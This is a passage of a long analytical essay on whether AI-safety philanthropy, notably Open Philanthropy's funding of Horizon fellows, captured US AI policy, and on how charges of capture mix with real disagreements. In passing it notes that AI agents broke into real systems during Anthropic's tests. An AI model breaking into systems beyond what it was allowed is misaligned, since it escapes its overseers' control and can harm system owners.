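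The claim about screening was incomplete. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that the fellowship valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. The first round probably favoured people interested in catastrophic risks but did not test their beliefs. By October 2023, Horizon's web page about the fellowship no longer had the wording about shared interests.

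Horizon's tax filing, reproduced by Civic Intelligence, mentions a conflict-of-interest policy for selecting fellows. The policy could stop a board member from choosing a friend, but it doesn't address Stretton's objection to what fellows do after Horizon selects them.

The best defence of the programme is that Congress badly needed the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* states that less than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. Founders Pledge recommends donations to Horizon, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but critics of the network told Politico much the same. This shortage explains why a senator who didn't want the donor's agenda would still accept a fellow. It also makes the donor more powerful, because an office with only one person who understands AI has nobody else who can check that person's advice.

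### Larger sums and unnamed donors

Coefficient Giving now gives far more to AI than it did in 2024. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports AI grants of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects over $1 billion for 2026. Grants in August 2026 alone came to $352 million. Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the organization's 2025 giving to all causes at over $1 billion, so AI received about a third. In 2026 the organization also expects to give about $1 billion to global health charities, which The Next Web reports as a one-off surge.

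Much of the AI money pays for technical research, so the $1 billion shouldn't be treated as a lobbying budget. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new organization for alignment research. But research money can shape policy too. Coefficient Giving has renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million, and Epoch AI provided the outside check on Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview. The same donor therefore pays for some of the evidence about AI's dangers and for some of the people who explain that evidence to politicians, though this doesn't make Epoch AI's findings wrong.

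Horizon has grown more slowly. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026) reports that the 2025 class, Horizon's largest until then, had 27 fellows, and quotes Horizon's claim to have helped more than 150 people move into technology policy in three years. Binghamton University's recruitment notice, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 and states that over 90% of former fellows went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Any influence the donor has can therefore outlast the fellowship.

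It is hard to tell who pays for Horizon now. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million, and an affiliate of Open Philanthropy gave another $0.1 million. About $17.7 million came through donor-advised funds, which let people give without appearing by name in the filings. Moskovitz and Tuna's share is therefore at least:

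11.9 ÷ 30.1 ≈ 40%

If all the unnamed money were theirs too, it would be:

(11.9 + 17.7) ÷ 30.1 ≈ 98%

The true figure could be anywhere between the two. Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), but that rule still allows donations from a company's founders or staff. David Skaggs, a former congressman who once chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that there should be "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon could largely meet that demand by naming the people behind the $17.7 million.

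On the other hand, Horizon no longer seems to urgently need its next grant. According to Grantable, it had about $20 million in assets at the end of 2024 and spent $5.2 million that year. At that rate, unlike the invented coalition, it could operate for more than three years without any donors.

### Which baseline?

Raji and Venkatasubramanian measured AI policy against a baseline on which harms from existing systems come first. Conservative critics use a different baseline. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objects mainly to fellows' work on limiting chip exports to China. Forlini (2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on the movement for promoting AI "doom" in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Critics of those attacks call them a distraction from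 growing public concern about AI risk, the reverse of the 2023 complaint. The same policy may disappoint civil rights campaigners and please chip exporters, so accusers would need to choose a baseline before they could show that policy had departed from it.

Coefficient Giving says it chooses causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which makes it easier to hold to account. The early grants are fairly easy to defend by this standard, because it began funding AI safety in 2015, when hardly anyone else did. Berger told Smith that the reasoning was "a low probability, but a really big outcome", and that the bets had aged well. He is hardly a neutral judge of that, but now that AI agents have broken into real systems, the concern is harder to dismiss as "science fiction" than it was in 2023.

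AI safety is less neglected than it was, so further growth in funding needs a stronger justification. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion from the main AI safety funders in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving, whose AI grants have grown roughly sixfold in two years. Coefficient Giving answers that powerful AI may arrive sooner than experts had expected, and that good projects outnumber the people available to work on them. Those reasons are relevant, but Berger told Smith that the organization doesn't spend more on American democracy because that cause is less neglected, and he should expect people to ask whether the same reasoning applies to AI safety.

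The donor's position is weaker in Congress, which answers to voters rather than to a calculation of expected value. Berger argues that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical case that would not win a majority vote. That is a good argument for funding malaria nets or alignment research, but an awkward one for paying a legislature's staff, because majorities are supposed to decide there. The donor's best answer is that senators still choose which bills to support and can ignore a fellow's advice.

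### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Most of the people Politico named seem to have worried about catastrophic risk before the grants arrived. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was already prominent in the effective altruism movement and could spend both 2023 grants at his discretion. CSET opened with Open Philanthropy's money, so it had no earlier agenda for the donor to displace.

A donor can still change a debate by funding people who already share its views. Suppose it funds ten experts who fear a catastrophe, and nobody funds ten who study faulty welfare software. A senator who asks around will hear mostly about catastrophe, even though every expert is sincere. Raji complained of a similar imbalance in 2023, when she said campaigners on present harms had less money and were less coordinated.

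The clearest evidence of deliberate action is an email from April 2023. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, sent members of another donor's network a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said the plan wasn't final and that funders cannot influence its findings. The email shows that someone in the network discreetly tried to get a particular law passed. To tie this effort to Open Philanthropy, a critic would need some evidence that the donor asked for the plan or chose RAND in order to get it.

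The evidence about the fellows is mixed. Senators' offices told Politico that the senators made their own decisions, but they would say this whether or not it was true. The fellows' work is better evidence. One on the Senate Commerce Committee worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, and another helped run a federal programme of free Covid tests. Others studied technology in Africa or ways to audit AI tools for fairness. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments.

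Horizon's placement process would allow a better test. Most fellows receive several offers and choose one, so every year some offices want a fellow and don't get one. A researcher could compare the bills and hearings of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that made an offer but didn't get one, though nobody seems to have done this. If the first group moved toward catastrophic risk and the second didn't, that would be good evidence that the fellows made a difference.

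### How the prediction turned out

The critics of 2023 described a network and predicted what would happen if it succeeded, so their predictions can be compared with later events.

| What critics expected | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced AI | Congress passed no licensing law | Wrong so far |
| Federal action on long-term risk | An order of October 2023 made developers report safety tests; Trump rescinded it in January 2025 | Right for under 15 months |
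| Rules that protect the largest companies | California and New York put the heaviest duties on the largest developers | Mostly wrong |
| Neglect of present harms | New laws on deepfakes, chatbots and discrimination | Mostly wrong |
| One brief burst of interest from Congress | Interest returned in 2026 | Wrong |

The executive order is the critics' strongest example. The Washington Examiner reports that Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House next week". President Biden signed the order days later. Matheny may have overstated RAND's role, since heads of think tanks like to tell their staff that the work matters, and the White House had already obtained promises of safety testing from seven companies that July. RAND probably had some influence on the text, but the order also covered present harms. Trump's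 decision to rescind it on his first day back in office was therefore a loss for campaigners on present harms as well as those on catastrophic risk.

Chip exports are a harder case to judge. Senator Jim Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. Congress left the bill out of that year's final defence act. Banks's office didn't tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it. People worried about China's army also wanted such limits, whatever they thought of AI catastrophe. As with the radio band in 1927, it is difficult to credit one group with a policy that others wanted for their own reasons.

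The donor's side did better in the states. An affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, co-sponsored a strict California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Neither law requires a licence. Horizon's fellowship is an unlikely cause of either law, because it places people in federal offices and Washington think tanks.

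Raji expected safety rules to entrench the leading companies, while Levine said they would burden those companies most. SB 53 fits Levine's view better, since its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But Raji's concern has some basis, because Anthropic endorsed the law, and a company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when the law requires one.

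Lawmakers did not stop addressing present harms either. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, though it later delayed the law's start date. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and California set rules for companion chatbots. This fits the earlier evidence that concern about catastrophe does little to distract people from immediate risks. None of this proves that present harms got as much attention as they deserved.

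The attempts to block state AI laws also count against the idea that the donor controlled federal policy, since a donor with that much control would probably have prevented them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The donor's allies can't take all the credit for the Senate vote, because the ban would also have blocked laws on discrimination and child safety, and campaigners on those subjects fought it.

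The charge that the donor captured federal AI policy fails because agenda capture requires a lasting shift. Voters replaced the government in 2024, and the new one reversed the policy within hours of taking office. But in 2023 the donor did have an unusually large influence over who was available to advise Congress on AI, and it was not always open about its preferences.

### Money on the other side

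*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) compared the Horizon money with ordinary corporate lobbying. The table adds later sums, including those of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates).

| Who paid | Amount | When | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nearly $69 million | 2022 | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
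| Open Philanthropy | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | The first Horizon fellows |
| Open Philanthropy | $97 million | 2019–2021 | CSET |
| Backers of Leading the Future | Over $100 million | From 2025 | Elections |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | 2025 | AI safety, security and training new people |

Either side can support its case by choosing which two rows to compare. The companies spent 23 times as much on lobbying as the donor spent on the first fellows, but their total covers taxes and antitrust as well as AI. Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 is five times the companies' lobbying bill, but most of it was not spent on influencing politicians. A useful comparison would count only money meant to influence AI policy, but neither side publishes that figure.

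Leading the Future is the easiest to classify, because its purpose is political. It aimed to discourage regulation, with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Yet Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that political committees supporting AI safety had become a major force. They write for Transformer, whose main funder is on the safety side, but donations can easily be checked in public campaign filings. The safety side has corporate as well as philanthropic money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

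Capture is less likely when both sides have money, because a politician who hears from both can check what each says about the other and seek support from one if the other withdraws it. For the coalition, a second funder with different priorities would have made it easier for the director to restore the missing study.

But rival money doesn't rule out capture by the donor. Leading the Future appeared almost two years after Politico's article, so it isn't evidence that anyone balanced the donor's influence in 2023. Opposing funders can also dominate different parts of politics, one by paying for experts in Senate offices and the other by frightening candidates at elections. And when people made rich by technology fund both sides, the two sides may argue over how tightly to regulate the most advanced models while neither pays anyone to raise other problems, such as faulty software that wrongly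 cuts off people's welfare payments.

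## When is a charge of capture really a disagreement about values or facts?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was answering a post by Jack Clark, and he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the accusation "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

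Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous AI is and what regulation costs, so they could have ended up on opposite sides even if neither had anything to gain. A charge of capture adds a claim about motive, which needs its own evidence.

### What the camps say about each other

Other camps in AI policy make similar accusations. People who fear a catastrophe complain that attention to that risk is being diluted, and Tegmark felt that the organizers of the Paris summit were trying to "undo Bletchley". Researchers who study present harms say that talk of catastrophe distracts from their work. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, accused Tegmark's Future of Life Institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". They traced this to the "dangerous ideology" of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.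 They also thought that talk of powerful digital minds suited companies because it shifted responsibility from the builders to the machines.

Advocates of access complain of exclusion, while opponents of regulation complain of a lobby that uses fear. Mottley, for example, said that small states often can't comment on rules that affect them. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said an "AI safety industrial complex" was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

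Each accusation involves questions of fact and value on which people could disagree without being paid to.

| Accusation | A fact in dispute | A value in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts and companies diluted the safety agenda | How likely a catastrophe is | How much to give up now to prevent one |
| Talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms | Whether one concern crowds out the other | Whether people already suffering come first |
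| Rich countries shut out poorer ones | Whether rules made elsewhere work locally | Who is entitled to decide |
| Safety companies use fear to get regulation | Whether the rules hurt small firms most | How much innovation to give up for safety |

People also use "capture" for opposite fears. Wei and colleagues note that most commentators on AI use it as Sacks did, to mean that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors. Most of the experts they interviewed worried instead that industry would get weak rules or none. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, September 2026) warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, but also called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed. Noah and Sacks both distrust Anthropic's influence on regulation, but proof that Anthropic's motives were selfish would not settle their disagreement about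 whether AI needs more rules.

### Why sincere opponents look dishonest

The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward used the term "naive realism" for people's assumption that they see the world as it is, and that any reasonable person with the same information would agree. When someone still disagrees, people who assume this look for a flaw in that person, such as ideology or self-interest.

*Actual Versus Assumed Differences in Construal* (Robinson, Keltner and colleagues, 1995) compared how far apart 27 pro-choice and 25 pro-life students were with how far apart they thought they were. The students read six stories about women who had decided to have an abortion, rated their sympathy for each woman, and guessed how typical students on each side would answer. The two groups' average ratings differed by 2.0 points, but the pro-choice students' guesses implied a gap of 3.3 and the pro-life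 students' a gap of 3.7. Students on both sides also thought political ideology influenced them less than it influenced their opponents, or even their allies. In a second study, on an incident of racial violence, neutral students exaggerated the gap too, so a journalist with no stake in AI policy could also overestimate how much its camps disagree.

People are also bad at noticing their own biases. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students how susceptible they and the average American were to eight common biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated themselves at 5.31 and the average American at 6.75. Stanford students might be less biased than average, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller but still there,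 with students rating themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85.

Those students did not claim to procrastinate less than their classmates, probably because people notice when they are putting something off. The coalition's members would likewise notice a missed deadline more easily than a grant's influence on their opinions.

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 331 American Democrats and Republicans how much each party acted out of love for its own side and hatred of the other. Participants thought their own party was motivated more by love than by hatred. The control group thought the opposing party was motivated more by hatred, which they rated at 5.27, than by love, which they rated at 3.89. The researchers offered the other participants money for rating the opposing party accurately, and this group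 rated its hatred at 4.35 and its love at 4.70.

The payment reversed the pattern, so people seem able to judge opponents more generously when they have a reason to try. Some may have just guessed which answers would earn the money. But the paid group was also a little more optimistic about resolving the parties' conflict, which suggests the payment changed more than their ratings.

### Do the findings apply to policy specialists?

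None of these experiments tested people who work on AI policy, but other studies suggest that intelligence and experience don't remove the blind spot. JBHE's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015) describes a survey in which only one of 661 people said they were more biased than average. The blind spot was unrelated to intelligence. *Biases in ecological research* found that scientists thought bias was less of a risk in their own studies than in other studies in their field. This gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists.

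Knowing about bias may not help much either. In three large studies, *Bias in bias recognition* (2020) found that people saw more bias in others than in themselves, especially if they strongly believed that biases exist. People who study capture may be especially prone to this.

Feeling threatened can make the suspicion worse. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* found that people who felt more threatened by another group thought worse of its motives, but didn't think any better of their own group's motives. This kind of threat is common in AI policy, where some campaigners think their opponents will help cause a catastrophe and others think their opponents will ruin an industry.

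The blind spot probably applies best to policy specialists, since researchers have found it among scientists. The result about love and hatred applies less well, because critics who allege capture usually suspect greed or ambition. Specialists may also know their opponents personally or have read their grant agreements, so their suspicions may be better founded than a student's guess about a stranger.

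### How an accusation can end an argument

Wallach argues that a charge of capture lets people present an accusation of bad faith as neutral science. His example is Kwak's concept of cultural capture. Someone who wants stricter banking rules gets a debate on the merits, while someone who wants looser ones may be told that bankers have unconsciously shaped their judgement. Any reply can then be dismissed as further evidence of capture.

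In September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic renewed political interest in regulating AI, David Sacks similarly suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Anyone who accepts this can ignore Coxon's warning without checking whether it was true. Sacks also told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). This opinion about the danger itself is more useful for a debate, because people can compare it with the results of tests on AI models.

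Accusers can have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and executives whose charges of capture seem self-serving. Their examples include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in AI start-ups may profit from light regulation. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks, disclosed that his own firm has invested in the company. Critics who dismiss Sacks or Hoffman because of these interests would make the mistake that Wallach describes.

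But accusations of capture can also help open a debate, as Wallach himself recounts of the 1970s. Politicians as different as Ted Kennedy and Ronald Reagan took up the idea, and the government dismantled rules that had limited competition in air travel, trucking and long-distance calls. Wallach thinks the public benefited, although some of the evidence for the theory was shoddy. The judge Richard Posner has suggested that retiring the term "regulatory capture" might make discussion clearer. But that would make a real problem harder to name, and people would presumably find another word for their suspicions.

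### When the suspicion is right

Respecting sincere disagreement can also shield real influence from scrutiny. People accused of capture are as prone as their accusers to overlook their own bias. According to JBHE, most doctors agree that a gift could unconsciously bias other doctors but think their own decisions are safe. Similarly, a grantee who says that money has never affected their views may be sincere and wrong.

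The experiments on motives also do not show that opponents are well-meaning. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency, not an error. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* studied supporters of rival clubs and political parties in games where they could keep their money, help their own group or harm the other. Hostility motivated some of them, depending partly on how strong the rivalry was.

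Sincere and selfish people can also want the same rule. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with laws against selling alcohol on Sundays in the American South. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because legal shops closed for the day. The bootleggers' profit is therefore not evidence that the Baptists were insincere or that the laws were bad.

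The details of a law can still show who had more influence. Baptists would want the police to arrest bootleggers, while bootleggers would prefer a law that closed legal liquor shops and left illegal sellers alone. A critic should look for clauses on which the two groups would disagree.

In a more recent example, Philip Morris lobbied in the 2000s for the FDA to regulate tobacco, which many public-health campaigners also wanted. Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company mainly wanted rules that would hinder new competitors.

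Sacks in effect called Anthropic a bootlegger. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of California SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge as it applies to SB 53, since a company trying to block newcomers would be unlikely to ask the state to exempt them. But Sacks had complained about state regulation in general. And a start-up may be a competitor rather than a customer if it builds on another company's free model instead of paying for Claude.

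Sacks turned to those free models in July 2026. According to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he said that treating Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft would hurt American developers who build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". This is a more plausible account of what Anthropic could gain, but the company could sincerely object to theft and also profit from stopping it.

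### Swapping the facts

Asking each person what they would do if the other were right about the facts can show whether they disagree about facts or values. Suppose two members of the coalition, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether catastrophic risk or present harms should come first. Ana puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2%. Ben puts it at 0.5% and gives work on present harms 2.5 times as much weight as she does. The table uses the earlier invented figures for a year's work, with the gain on catastrophic risk listed first.

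| | If the chance is 2% | If the chance is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.20 against 0.10: catastrophic risk first | 0.05 against 0.10: present harms first |
| Ben | 0.20 against 0.25: present harms first | 0.05 against 0.25: present harms first |

Ana would agree with Ben if she accepted his estimate, so her priorities depend on the facts they dispute. Ben would keep his priorities even if he accepted Ana's estimate, and would change them only if the chance rose above 2.5%. More evidence might therefore persuade Ana but not Ben, which could make him look stubborn or bought, even though his values are enough to explain his answer.

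It would be more suspicious if Ana accepted the 0.5% estimate, named no value that justified her priorities, and still wanted the money to go to catastrophic risk. She might just be reasoning badly, but who paid her would be worth checking.

### Testing a real dispute

In March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter's evidence included a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a statement that accused the institute of fearmongering. Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter set out priorities and a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed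 campaign citing their research*). The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

Four questions can help an outsider judge whether such opponents are sincere.

*Can each side describe the other's view in a way the other would accept?* Neither side did this well. The institute cited the paper to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks, but Gebru and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think such language exaggerates what AI can do. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, but they listed the spread of synthetic media among those harms and agreed with the letter's proposal for watermarks to identify such media.

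The institute did better in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where it called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power "deeply concerning". But it answered the complaint about hype by discussing how capable AI was becoming, and ignored the objection that hype lets companies avoid blame. Failing this test suggests misunderstanding more than dishonesty, and a good lobbyist could pass it easily.

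*Did the view come before the money?* PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. The institute had worked on extreme risks since its founding in 2014, before that grant and Musk's $10 million gift in January 2015. Mitchell's concerns also predate her job at Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts open models, since she helped write the 2021 paper while working at Google. Neither side seems to have invented its view for a funder, though money can still help people keep or promote a view.

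*Has the person taken positions that go against the partner's interests?* *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* says Google pushed out the paper's authors for writing it. Only Gebru and Mitchell worked there, and Google gave other reasons for their departures. Still, they criticized a technology their employer was developing, which is good evidence that they weren't serving its interests.

The pause letter is poor evidence of the institute's independence from Musk. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a post on spinellis.gr, argues that a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have let other companies, including some that employed signatories, catch up with OpenAI. Musk had left OpenAI on bad terms. But in September 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which would also restrict Musk's company xAI. This is better evidence of independence, though weaker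 if Musk had stopped funding the institute by then.

Sacks has used a harsher version of this test, asking why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). One answer, which the institute suggested in 2023, is that labs might want a pause but feel competitive pressure to continue. Stopping alone may lose a company customers without making anyone safer, so it can sincerely want a rule for everyone and keep working until there is one. This excuse doesn't apply to safety measures that a company could afford to take alone.

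*What finding would change the person's mind?* The institute admitted it might be wrong that AI could match people at almost any task, and sooner than many expected, but it named no result that would change its mind. Gebru and colleagues named none either, and called powerful digital minds "imaginary". The break-ins during Anthropic's tests have since made that word harder to defend. Their argument about responsibility still holds, because they could answer that the company misconfigured those tests. Their claim about distraction can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against it as a claim about public opinion. Evidence that a regulator had dropped discrimination cases to work on catastrophic risk would support it.

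The two sides mainly disagreed about how capable AI would become and whether concern about catastrophe draws attention away from other harms. They also disagreed about who should be heard. Gebru and colleagues wanted artists, gig workers and migrants who face automated border controls to have a say. No test of an AI model can show how much weight these people's views deserve. Mitchell may be right that the letter benefited the institute's supporters, but this doesn't show that the supporters shaped it.

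The institute has since campaigned on present harms as well. In October 2023 it joined the youth group Encode Justice in calling for American policies on both current and future harms, and in March 2026 it announced work with Florida's state agencies on dangerous AI companions. This supports its claim to care about present harms, but it could also be a tactic of the kind Trippenbach and colleagues recommended to campaigners. A better test would be whether the institute kept funding its work on AI companions if that work stopped helping the campaign against superintelligence.
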